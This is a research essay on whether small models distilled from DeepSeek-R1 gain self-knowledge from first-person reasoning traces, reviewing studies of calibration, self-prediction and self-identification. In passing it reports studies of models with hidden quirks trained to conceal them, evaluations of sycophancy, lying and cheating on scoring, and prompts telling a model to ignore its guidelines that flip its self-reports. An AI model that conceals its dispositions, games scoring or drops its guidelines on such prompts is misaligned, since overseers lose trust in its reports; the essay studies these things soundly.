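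Perry distinguishes what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state and will all look in their own carts, although each has a belief about a different person. He treats readiness to say the sentence as one criterion for being in that state, at least for articulate, sincere adults. Fine-tuning undermines this criterion because it trains a student model to produce the sentence whether or not the model would act accordingly, so the evidence has to come from what the system does. Some philosophers deny that indexicals such as "I" play a special role in explaining action, a role Perry defended again in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022).

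Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, ran an experiment much like the supermarket case. In a guessing game, they placed the message "I'm the setter for this game" in the conversation as either the model's own earlier message or the user's. The model should tell the user to go ahead if the message was its own, and guess a number if it was the user's. In short trials, four of the six models always took the right role. The other two nearly always played the setter, even when the "I" referred to the user.

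Li and colleagues also asked 25 open models who had written a given message. The wording was the same whether the message appeared as the assistant's, the user's or the system's. Seven models recognised their own messages. The 70B Llama model distilled from R1 did not. It labelled 9% of its own messages as its own, along with 14% of the user's and 16% of the system's. Training on R1's first-person text was evidently not enough to give it this ability. Li and colleagues did not test the Llama model it started from, so the result does not show whether distillation made any difference. The test also covers only part of self-identification, because it counts a message as the model's own if it appears in the assistant's place in the conversation, whoever generated it.

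### The argument that the voice teaches a self-model

The argument for a link between first-person voice and a self-model is that, to predict "I'm not sure" well, a model has to predict when the writer is unsure. After training, the student writes the traces itself, so on this argument it must represent its own uncertainty.

The first premise has some merit, because training rewards the student for learning where doubt occurs as well as how often. Suppose a teacher expresses doubt after 5% of its steps. A student that predicts doubt at this rate on every step has an average loss of about 0.20 per step (in natural logarithms). If the student can also identify the hardest fifth of the steps, where the teacher expresses doubt 21% of the time compared with 1% elsewhere, its loss falls to about 0.15.

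However, the student has to predict when R1 writes an expression of doubt, which may not be when R1 was likely to be wrong. No reward measured whether R1's hesitations were apt, and human annotators had rewritten some of the traces that shaped its style. Many cues for doubt are also in the text, such as two conflicting results or an unusually messy fraction, so the student could often predict an expression of doubt without having any doubt itself.

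The second premise is true when the student is in use but false during fine-tuning, when the text it learns from is the teacher's. This is the most serious objection to the argument, and it follows from the loss. At a given point in a trace, let $p_T$ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token and $p_\theta$ the student's. The student's expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta] = H(p_T) + \text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

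The first term is the teacher's unpredictability, which the student cannot change. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two match. The student therefore does best when it writes "I'm not sure" exactly as often as R1 would at that point, regardless of the student's own error rate, which the formula does not include.

A student that imitated R1 perfectly could repeat R1's doubts without harm, because it would also have R1's mathematical ability and the doubts would suit it. But a model of 1.5 billion parameters seems likely to copy R1's voice more easily than its skill. It would then resemble Perry's Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years in the same belief states as before, but with mostly false beliefs about himself because his situation has changed. For example, "This step is easy for me" may have been true of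 R1 but false of the student that repeats it.

A weaker form of the conclusion could still hold. A small model lacks information about what is hard for R1, but it has information about what is hard for itself. When several continuations are almost equally likely under the small model, R1 may well have expressed doubt at the same point. Training could therefore link the student's uncertainty to the words "I'm not sure", because that uncertainty helps predict R1's. The student would then be able to estimate its own errors to some degree, even though no one intended this. This version predicts that the student will express doubt on problem B, which it usually fails and R1 usually solves, whereas pure copying predicts confidence there.

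DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its six student models after distillation. Doing so would strengthen the argument for a self-model, because each student would learn from its own attempts and earn a reward when a "wait" led it to catch its own mistakes.

### Genre, role play and real monitoring

The opposing view is that the student learns a genre, or plays a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that chatbot behaviour is best understood as role play, which lets an observer talk about what the character believes without attributing the belief to the model. On this view, a distilled student plays a careful, slightly anxious mathematician, and it writes "I'm not sure" because the phrase is conventional for that character and genre.

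Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object even to calling such text thoughts. They suggest that humanlike passages may imitate cultural routines in the training data. They also criticize the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported. They argue that while a person may say "aha" because something has just changed in their mind, a model has no internal state of that kind, and writing "aha" only adds one token to its context.

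That is a fair account of what carries over from one token to the next, but it leaves out the computation that produced the "aha". The model computed that token from the whole text so far, and the computation could have registered a mistake or a shortcut before the text mentioned one. Venhoff and colleagues found internal directions in models distilled from R1 that make backtracking and statements of uncertainty more or less frequent, so these phrases have identifiable causes inside the model. That finding does not establish whether the causes include anything like noticing an error.

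The critique is stronger as a warning to readers. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which people who saw a model's answer with its trace or a summary were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone. They hold that traces can have a meaning humans can read but need not have one. If they are right, readers cannot infer from the words "I'm not sure" that the student is unsure, though the student could still have an estimate of its own error.

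According to Šekrst, a machine's statement is evidence for the state it reports only if the statement is about that machine and the state helped cause it. In R1's traces, the "I" in "I'm not sure" refers to R1, or to the character DeepSeek designed. The student's copy of that sentence counts as evidence only if "I" refers to the student and the student's own uncertainty helped produce the sentence. The same standard applies to "I'm certain" and to a trained denial of having any inner states.

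A defender of the self-model view can reply that some roles can't be played without the real skill. An actor can portray a chess master using memorised moves, but must play good chess to beat strong players in unscripted games. Likewise, if a student model's doubts reliably fall on its own wrong steps, it must be detecting something about those steps, even if the anxious mathematician it plays is fictional.

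Fine-tuning trains the student to predict R1's traces, so the student has to monitor its own reasoning only as much as that prediction requires. Even well-placed doubt may show only that the student can spot errors in text, which is derivation tracking. Doubt is evidence of a self-model when it follows the student's own weaknesses rather than those of R1 or of mathematicians in general.

### Four hard cases

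Suppose an editor replaces every "I" in a training set with "the solver". The student will now write "the solver is not sure that's right" in the same places. The order of steps, the doubts and the corrections are unchanged, so the student has the same opportunity to learn derivation tracking and error estimation. If it always uses "the solver" for whoever is writing, the phrase works just like "I". Charles de Gaulle, whom Perry mentions, referred to himself by name and presumably knew he was talking about himself. The new wording could cause confusion only when the prompt also contains someone else's solution, because "the solver slipped in line 4" could then refer to either writer.

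A conventional theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, might log "branch 3: contradiction at depth 5; return to node 2". It has derivation tracking and control but no first-person voice. If it also kept a table of how often each of its methods succeeds on each kind of goal, it would have a form of error estimation and ability knowledge. It would still lack self-identification, because nothing in the table represents the prover as an AI system among people.

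A student trained on such logs would not necessarily gain what the prover has. Kambhampati and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which their group trained models on mazes together with logs from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. Because A* follows fixed rules, the researchers could check whether each log the models wrote was valid. Validity and correct solutions were only loosely related, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze. On an open grid without walls, where A* needs very little search, a model often wrote extremely long logs. Removing the first person therefore does not solve the copying problem, because an entry that records a search step in A*'s own log may record nothing in a student's.

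A student model that writes "wait" at random shows the difference between control and monitoring. Suppose it makes a slip in 10% of its steps, writes "wait" after a random 20% of steps, and rechecks those steps, which fixes 80% of the slips in them. The share of bad steps falls from 10% to 8.4%. If the student wrote "wait" only after its slips, the share would fall to 2% with half as many rechecks. Because even random rechecking improves accuracy, an accuracy gain from "wait" doesn't show that a model can detect its own errors.

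An experiment on R1's 8B Llama student comes close to this case. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found an internal feature that is active on conversational expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it at every token while the student solved arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the student verified its results and backtracked more often. Because they strengthened the feature whether or not a step was wrong, the intervention carried no information about errors. The student may have used its own monitoring to decide what to do next, but the improvement can't show that it did.

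Training text may be useful even when it doesn't concern the problem being solved. Kambhampati and colleagues report that models trained on mazes paired with the logs of *other* mazes performed as well as models trained on the right logs, or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training set mixed the two kinds. They suspect that a consistent pattern helps. These models learned from mazes and A* logs, so it is unclear how much of this applies to models trained on R1's prose.

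The last case is a trace that reads as several speakers. Kim, Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro divide traces into distinct perspectives. It identified five in an R1 trace on a chemistry problem, including a sceptical verifier and one that recalls similar reactions, but only one in DeepSeek-V3's trace on the same problem. To validate the method, the researchers removed the speaker labels from human debates and compared Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers with the true numbers, finding a correlation of 0.86. But every debate had at least two participants, so this does not show how often Gemini would find several speakers in one person's notes. Kambhampati and colleagues object that analyses of this type do not connect the trace's narrative to the final answer, though the steering experiment gives some causal evidence.

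If the description is right, it counts against the idea that the student learns a single self from the word "I". One voice proposes an answer, another writes "I'm not sure", and "I" refers to each in turn. *DialogueReason* (2025) suggests giving remarks like *DeepSeek-R1*'s "wait" to a separate reflection agent, alongside agents for analogies and counterexamples. All the agents can read the same text, so the system can still track its derivation. An error estimate also remains meaningful, since it concerns the answer the whole system will give.

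In the same study, a 3-billion-parameter model rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to write "we", which Kim, Lai and colleagues interpret as two personas acknowledging that they are a group. The pronoun is weak evidence, because a mathematician working alone also writes "we". The researchers leave open whether such traces simulate a group or a single mind simulating a group.

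### Which senses need the first person

Only the pronoun habit requires first-person wording. A student model can track a derivation with entries such as "route 1 failed" and report its chance of error as "probability of error 0.3" without mentioning a reasoner. But an editor who deletes the failed attempts and doubts along with the first-person wording would remove material from which the student might learn both abilities.

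Ability knowledge can take the form of a table, as in the theorem prover, if the designers build the system to consult the table about itself. Without that built-in connection, the system would have to recognise that the entries describe it, as the 7B student would when it reads a report on its long division. Self-identification always requires such a connection, and Perry's point applies here: something in the system must function as "I", though it need not be a pronoun. Li and colleagues traced the models' ability to recognise their own messages to a few internal directions. When they overwrote these with values from a user's message, the models stopped claiming their own messages.

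Most mathematics problems do little to make a student develop that kind of marker, because each involves only one derivation and it hardly matters whose it is. It is therefore coherent to design a tool that reports its own chance of error without identifying itself as a particular AI system. Whether its training text uses "I" does not determine whether the design has succeeded.

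## Whether students come to know or describe themselves

The most direct test of what first-person traces teach a student about itself would measure one model's self-knowledge before and after training it only on mathematical traces. Training a second copy on impersonal versions of the same traces would show whether the wording mattered. None of the studies below uses this design. Most compare finished models whose whole training differed, or test models without varying their training on traces. They still provide evidence about error estimation, models' knowledge of their own abilities, and self-identification, with the most evidence on error estimation.

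### Stated confidence

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants from the same four model families, all with about 32 billion parameters. One of the six was R1's 32B Qwen student, which they paired with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions, and the other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests. The prompt told the model to answer the question, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

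For $N$ answers with stated confidence $c_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, two of the measures are

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by confidence level and averages the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. The third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has a perfect ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Lowering confidence on every answer can therefore improve an overconfident model's ECE, but raising its AUROC requires some ability to tell right answers from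 wrong ones.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the published results for QwQ-32B and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode are identical to three decimals on all six sets, so one of them is probably a copying error. The count also seems to leave out ECE on the multiple-choice tests, since R1's student had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). Correcting for both problems does not change the overall pattern.

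These are the TriviaQA results for R1's student and its counterpart, including several variations that Yoon and colleagues tried:

| Model and condition | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1's 32B student | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Student, doubt edited out of its trace | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Student, alternatives and backtracking edited out | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
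| Student, no trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, confidence requested in a second turn | 70.9% | 0.135 | 0.714 |
| The same model, shown three of the student's traces | 70.9% | 0.091 | 0.784 |

The student's ECE was a third of the ordinary model's at almost the same accuracy, but its AUROC was barely higher. When Yoon and colleagues sampled the student's answers at the recommended temperature instead of always taking the most likely token, its AUROC was 0.767, marginally below the ordinary model's. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels, while the student used a wider range. On these questions, then, the student mainly learned to state less confidence and became little better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

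A general habit of hedging would produce this result, and the student could have learned it from R1's traces. Its score on NonambigQA fits that explanation. It answered only 49.1% of the questions correctly but rarely stated a confidence below 55%, so its ECE rose to 0.195. On the mathematical part of SuperGPQA, the AUROC improved from 0.621 to 0.677, but the student was also much more accurate there than its counterpart. Some other reasoning models made larger gains. On TriviaQA, for example, the AUROC was 0.675 for the ordinary GLM-4 model and 0.777 for GLM-Z1, the reasoning model from the same family.

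Editing the traces helps show where the student's calibration comes from. GPT-4.1 rewrote each trace to remove expressions of doubt, and the student then stated its confidence based on the new version. It became overconfident again but separated right from wrong answers better than before, with a higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this improvement to the student now choosing almost exclusively between 95% and 65%. The student therefore did not need phrases like "I'm not sure" to identify its shaky answers. The edit was imperfect, though, and one sample trace still contains "Wait, maybe it's from another country."

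Removing the alternatives and the backtracking did more damage, worsening both measures. A trace in which the model considers Sweden, Norway and Denmark before settling on one shows any reader that the answer was uncertain, and a student could base its confidence on that record as a reader would. Consistent with this, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of the trace became available, while the ordinary models' mostly did not. Adding "Wait," at the end to force further thinking brought no reliable improvement.

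The last two rows of the table are evidence against a trained self-model as the explanation. Three example traces in the prompt improved the calibration of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct without any change to its weights. The effect was larger for GLM-4, whose ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and whose AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The models already had what they needed to judge their answers, and the examples gave them a procedure for using it. Training a student on traces may do much the same by making the procedure automatic.

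R1's student also rarely reasoned about its own confidence, although the prompt asked it to assess this. Yoon and colleagues found explicit reasoning of this kind in only four of the 100 traces they read. To elicit it, they had to insert a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process". The extra reasoning made only a small difference, since the ECE without it was 0.063. The student had learned from hundreds of thousands of traces that use "I" and express doubt, but the doubts it expressed were about subjects such as the Order of the Elephant or the council of Athens, and hardly ever about its own reliability.

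These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training on traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went through Alibaba's full post-training, while R1's student was trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, a quarter of which were not reasoning traces. The experiment with three examples isolates the effect of reading traces, not of learning to write them. Yoon and colleagues also did not compare the student's confidence with R1's error rates, so their results cannot show whether that confidence reflects an estimate of the student's own errors or a sense of what is generally difficult.

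### Doubt on right and wrong paths

Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level after the trace was finished. Kim and colleagues examined doubts that appeared inside the trace without a visible error to prompt them. They sampled 80 responses from each of four reasoning models and had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning just before the doubt was on a wrong path. It was in 37.3% of cases for R1's 7B student, 23.9% for the 32B student, 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and 15.8% for Qwen3-14B. The average was 24.4%, so roughly three out of four doubts interrupted sound reasoning.

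That looks like poor self-monitoring, but a percentage of this kind, called precision, depends heavily on how often the model goes wrong in the first place. If $w$ is the share of all comparable points at which the model is on a wrong path, the precision $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = L\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad L = \frac{P(\text{doubt}\mid\text{wrong path})}{P(\text{doubt}\mid\text{right path})}$$

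$L$ measures how well a model's doubts pick out wrong paths. A model that writes "wait" at random has an $L$ of 1, and its precision equals the wrong-path share, $w$. The 7B student's precision is 37.3%. If $w$ were 10%, its $L$ would be 5.4, which is good detection. If $w$ were 37.3%, its doubts would be random, and if $w$ were 50%, they would be worse than random.

The 32B student may detect errors as well as the smaller one despite its lower figure. If both students had an $L$ of 3, wrong-path shares of 16.5% for the smaller and 9.5% for the larger would produce the precision that Kim and colleagues measured, and the larger student probably does go wrong less often. Each figure also has a standard error of about five percentage points, because there were only 80 judgements per model.

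Kim and colleagues do not report $w$, and test scores are a bad substitute. In their runs on AIME 2024, the 7B student failed half of the problems and the 32B student failed a fifth. Using those failure rates for $w$ gives $L$ values of 0.6 and 1.3, which would make the doubts look almost useless. But 500 of the 600 problems in their wider analysis are from MATH500, where DeepSeek measured failure rates of 7.2% and 5.7%, which give $L$ values of 7.7 and 5.2. Also, a response that ends in a wrong answer may be on a sound path for most of its length, and one that ends in a right answer may contain a long detour. Settling this would require the same judge to rate random points in the same traces where the model expressed no doubt.

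Kim and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that a student's expressions of doubt reflect its own uncertainty. R1's students used doubt words more often on the AIME than on easier tests, and the smaller students used them more than the larger ones. The difference between tests is weak evidence, because the AIME is presumably harder for R1 too, so a student that copied R1's doubts would show the same pattern.

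The difference between students is more informative. DeepSeek trained all of them on the same traces, so doubts tied only to the problem would be about equally frequent in each. Smaller students express more doubts, which suggests that their own difficulties matter. But they also write longer responses and make more errors, leaving contradictions in the text that would make any careful reader doubt it. Derivation tracking could therefore explain the extra doubts even if the students don't estimate their own reliability. A fairer test would count only doubts without a visible trigger, per thousand tokens.

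### Whether the words report an internal state

Kim and colleagues' theory includes a hidden variable for the model's internal assessment of how reliable its reasoning is. In their account, when the model expresses doubt, it puts this assessment into text that later steps can use. They assume this variable exists and do not measure it directly in their experiments.

One obvious candidate is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

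$$H_t = -\sum_a p_\theta(a \mid s_{t-1})\,\log p_\theta(a \mid s_{t-1})$$

Kim and colleagues found that entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base worked on AIME 2024. This weakens the suggestion that a student could learn to estimate its errors by writing "I'm not sure" whenever several continuations are about equally likely. A model can give similar probabilities to two phrasings of a correct step, and it can also give a wrong step a high probability. However, neither model was distilled from R1, and entropy is one of many signals that a network could use.

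Venhoff and colleagues found a steering vector for uncertainty in R1's students, and adding it produces more statements of doubt. This doesn't show that the students estimate their own errors, because the vector was computed from sentences that GPT-4o had labelled as uncertain. It may represent only "an expression of doubt belongs here", which would produce the same effect in a student with no estimate of its errors.

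Šekrst makes this objection to a different experiment, in which researchers built a direction from responses that affirm consciousness and responses that deny it. Steering along that direction changed what the model reported about itself. According to Šekrst, this shows that the report depends on its own precursor in the network, but not that it depends on the state it describes.

A better test would measure the uncertainty direction at each step of the student's ordinary traces, without intervening on the student. If the reading were higher at wrong steps, including those the student did not comment on, the direction would carry information about errors. Yoon and colleagues mention a related study, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), in which Zhang and others trained a probe, a small separate classifier, on reasoning models' hidden states. A successful probe shows that the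 network contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it writes "I'm not sure".

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Ability knowledge concerns lasting tendencies, so a test has to compare a model's self-reports with its behaviour across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on a task's scoring. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, running the frontier models both with and without reasoning.

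In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates and correlated its predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the model's behaviour perfectly across subjects, and 0 that they did not track it at all. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in, in any subject.

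Blandfort and Pawar's main contribution is a set of controls that take the self out of the question. They asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", and they checked how well *other* models' answers about themselves predicted the model under test. These are the average correlations:

| What the model saw | Answers about itself | Answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
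|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Giving the models more information improved their predictions, but asking them about "you" did not. When they saw the test items, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Models also showed no special insight when given their own records. Those that saw their measured behaviour in other situations reached +0.19, while a separate model that read the same records reached +0.28. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe AI assistants in general, probably because they learned about assistants from text and nothing in training rewarded them for tracking their own tendencies. A small part of what they describe may be specific to the model, since predictions from the exact items had a partial correlation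 of 0.12 with its behaviour after controlling for the other models' average behaviour.

The capability evaluation most closely resembles the case of a mathematics tool. Models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. A model's results had a correlation of 0.83 with the average performance of the other models, compared with 0.43 for its own item-informed predictions. A tool could therefore forecast its errors fairly well from a good knowledge of what AI models find hard, without any information about itself. This also makes self-knowledge difficult to demonstrate in this area, because there is so little variation left for it to explain.

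First-person framing clearly made models' predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they had the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On the capability evaluation, where a high score is creditable, the framing raised their predictions. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the comparisons they had specified in advance. It covers first-person wording in the question and doesn't show what such wording does in training text.

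Their comparison of frontier models with and without reasoning is more relevant to first-person deliberation. Reasoning left the models' direct self-reports largely unchanged. It improved predictions from the exact items for two of the three models, but it improved answers about AI agents in general about as much. Writing a trace before answering seems to have helped the models work through the items without giving them better access to their own tendencies.

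Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. They gave models four tasks and forbade written reasoning, so that a model could not write out its reply and read the answer from it. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word among the first ten of its own reply. In another, it had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after thinking at length. Overall, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

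The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. A word near the start of a reply depends on a single prompt, which is in the model's context, and answering a question about that word uses some of the same computation as writing the reply. A tendency to give in to objections across dozens of subjects does not appear in any single computation. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a similar distinction to explain why training can teach models to predict single replies more easily than general tendencies.

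Naphade and colleagues also ran a small experiment on how such knowledge might arise. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with words chosen at random from a list of 50, then asked "What will my first word likely be?", a question absent from the training data. The model's predictions improved, so ordinary imitation can teach a model something true about its own output. But the model only needed to associate each question with its word, which it could repeat whether asked for the answer or for a prediction of it. Similarly, a student of R1 might correctly predict that its next trace will begin with "Okay", but that prediction would be equally true of all six students.

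Two earlier studies used fine-tuning more directly. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict properties of their own replies and found that they did this better than other models trained on the same records. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a behaviour, such as taking risky options in economic choices, without describing it in words. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. This comes close to the retraining test for ability knowledge, since the self-description changed along with the behaviour. However, when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, self-prediction improved only for the kinds of item in the training data. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described their earlier behaviour.

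A student trained on hesitant traces may come to describe itself as hesitant, by analogy with Betley and colleagues' result, and the description would be true. But this would be knowledge of a writing habit, and a user could not learn from it which calculations the student tends to get wrong. The analogy remains a conjecture because none of these four studies compared models that had learned from reasoning traces with models that had not.

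### Which system the "I" refers to

A model's first-person claims to be an AI have a fairly clear origin, at least in small open models whose training data is public. Šekrst followed two model families through training and counted how often they made such claims. The first, Pythia-410M, was trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts were widely available. Across 34 pretraining checkpoints, only 62 of 42,500 continuations (0.15%) contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and all of them were accidental.

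Šekrst then compared OLMo 2 1B before and after post-training. The base model often wrote about chatbots in the third person, and 74% of its first-person AI claims came in response to prompts for a story about a chatbot. The ratio of continuations with first-person AI claims to those with third-person references to an AI rose thirtyfold, from 0.065 in the base model to 1.95 in the finished assistant. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in the pretraining text and well over 2,000 times per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues.

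The new self-description was unstable. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. Much of the trained self-description also disappeared when Šekrst left out the formatting that marks each speaker's turn.

This before-and-after comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole, and that training used chat data rather than reasoning traces. Still, it suggests that self-description depends on pairing "I" with statements about being an AI, as the dialogues did. A mathematical trace uses "I" in working through exponents and remainders. This strengthens the case that an R1 student's self-description comes from DeepSeek's self-cognition samples.

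Several researchers suspect that distillation can also lead a model to misidentify itself. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used automatically generated adversarial prompts to get past models' trained answers about their identity. Their strict score is the rate at which a model falsely identified itself as another known system. Replies from Alibaba's Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while those from the Qwen2.5 series mainly mentioned GPT. Lee and colleagues treat such replies as signs that a model learned from another company's outputs.

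Their other results point to a less specific cause. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B had a strict score of 0.208 and the instruction-tuned version 0.001. A base model can pick up a name from any web page that contains a chatbot's answers, and later training on the correct identity mostly suppresses it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.29 and DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model, scored 0.25. On a stricter measure that excludes prompts containing a model's name, R1 scored 0.05 and V3 scored 0.07. R1's extensive training in first-person reasoning thus had no consistent effect on how often it identified itself as another system.

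Lee and colleagues trained one student themselves, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-4o's responses. Over three passes, the average similarity between its answers and GPT-4o's in style, structure and content rose from 3.55 to 4.22 on a five-point scale for one set of prompts. They do not report an identity test on this student, the only one whose teacher they controlled.

Wrong names were still common in newer models. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles and images, with up to three follow-up turns. Among 16 models, the share of conversations that ended in a false first-person claim ranged from 0% to 82%. The share fell sharply in newer versions of some models, from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi. Krishna and Jain suggest that developers had strengthened the models' identity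 training. They did not study known teacher-student pairs, so their results do not show that distillation in general, or reasoning traces in particular, caused the false claims.

The best-controlled evidence that a student can adopt a teacher's self-description comes from models with implanted habits. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) started from 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Other researchers had given each version a hidden quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to admit the quirk. Prasanna and colleagues had each version answer ordinary chat questions and trained the original Llama model on the replies. They then asked teachers and students what made them different from other assistants, using three prompts that encouraged openness to different degrees.

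The teachers admitted their quirks in 4%, 7% and 22% of replies on average, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%. The students' figures are their peaks during training, which widens the gap somewhat. A control with a quirk-free teacher suggests that this effect is small. For 12 of the 14 quirks, the resulting student never "admitted" the quirk in more than 1.5% of replies. The students seem to have picked up knowledge of the quirk more readily than the habit of hiding it.

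Prasanna and colleagues thus isolate the effect of distillation, but their students learned from short chat replies and were mostly trained to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens. The students' gain also depended on sharing a starting point with the teacher, and was much smaller when an 8B Llama model learned from the same data. R1 and its students come from different base models, so R1 probably passed on little to them in this way.

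A laboratory that distils a model back into an earlier version of itself has more reason for concern, and editing the text might not help. Removing every reply that displayed a quirk did not significantly change how often the students reported having it. One teacher's quirk was to become peppier as a conversation went on, which its single replies could not show. Its student still described the quirk in more than 80% of its answers under the most direct prompt.

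## What stated doubt does while a model reasons

Only about a quarter of the unprompted doubts that Kim and colleagues examined were about reasoning that had gone wrong. Such imprecise doubts could still make a model more accurate if it has no better way to find its mistakes. Kim and colleagues based a theory of reasoning on this possibility. Several groups have run related experiments in which they inserted doubt or blocked the words that express it.

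### Silent divergence

The theory covers a model that works alone, without a calculator, a search engine or a person to correct it. Kim and colleagues expect stated doubt to matter less when a tool's result can expose a mistake, but they have not tested this.

Let $x$ be the question, $Y$ the answer, and $s_t$ the question followed by the first $t$ tokens of the trace. The information gain of a token is the drop in uncertainty about the answer:

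$$\Delta_t = H(Y\mid s_{t-1}) - H(Y\mid s_t)$$

Here the entropy $H$ measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible answers, whereas earlier it measured the spread over possible next tokens.

Most of a trace consists of procedural steps, such as calculations and substitutions, which bring the model closer to the answer as long as its reasoning is sound. In the invented trace about $2^{100}$, line 4 contains the slip $100 = 6\cdot 16 + 2$, and the rest of the line follows correctly from it. A solver that stopped there would answer 4 without having met a contradiction. Kim and colleagues call this silent divergence. Reactive correction can't repair it because no contradiction triggers the correction, but a proactive check such as line 6 can.

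To measure how ordinary models fail, the study had GPT-5 check 9,644 wrong responses from five Qwen models for signs of collapse, and it found them in 58%. These signs were repetition, loops, incoherence, drifting to another problem, and building on invented facts. Most are easy to see in the text, as in the loop on the sphere problem. Models therefore often carry on despite visible trouble, but the 58% figure does not measure how often a derivation that looks sound contains a mistake.

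Kim and colleagues also used GPT-5 to search the correct responses for traces that started down a wrong path and then abandoned it. Six ordinary models had between 10 and 44 such traces each in 4,800 responses, which is under 1%. Four reasoning models had between 622 and 755 each. Proactive corrections made up 22 to 35% of these traces for the reasoning models and 0 to 20.5% for the ordinary models, though the 20.5% represents only nine proactive corrections.

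These counts only partly fit the theory. Reactive corrections also increased, from at most 35 per ordinary model to at least 471 per reasoning model, which silent divergence does not explain. Reasoning models may be more likely to act on any sign of trouble. If they also wrote 4,800 responses each, successful proactive corrections occurred in only 3 to 5% of them, which limits how much these corrections can have directly improved accuracy. Most of the problems came from MATH500, so the share could be higher on harder tests.

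### The convergence result

Kim and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that once a solution has gone wrong, procedural steps are sure to provide information only when they expose an error. The second is that, as long as uncertainty is above a threshold $\eta$, every doubt token lowers it by at least $\delta$, whether or not an error is visible. If the model writes a doubt token with probability at least $\rho$ at each step, the expected time $\tau_\eta$ until uncertainty falls to $\eta$ satisfies

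$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_\eta] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[H_0]-\eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

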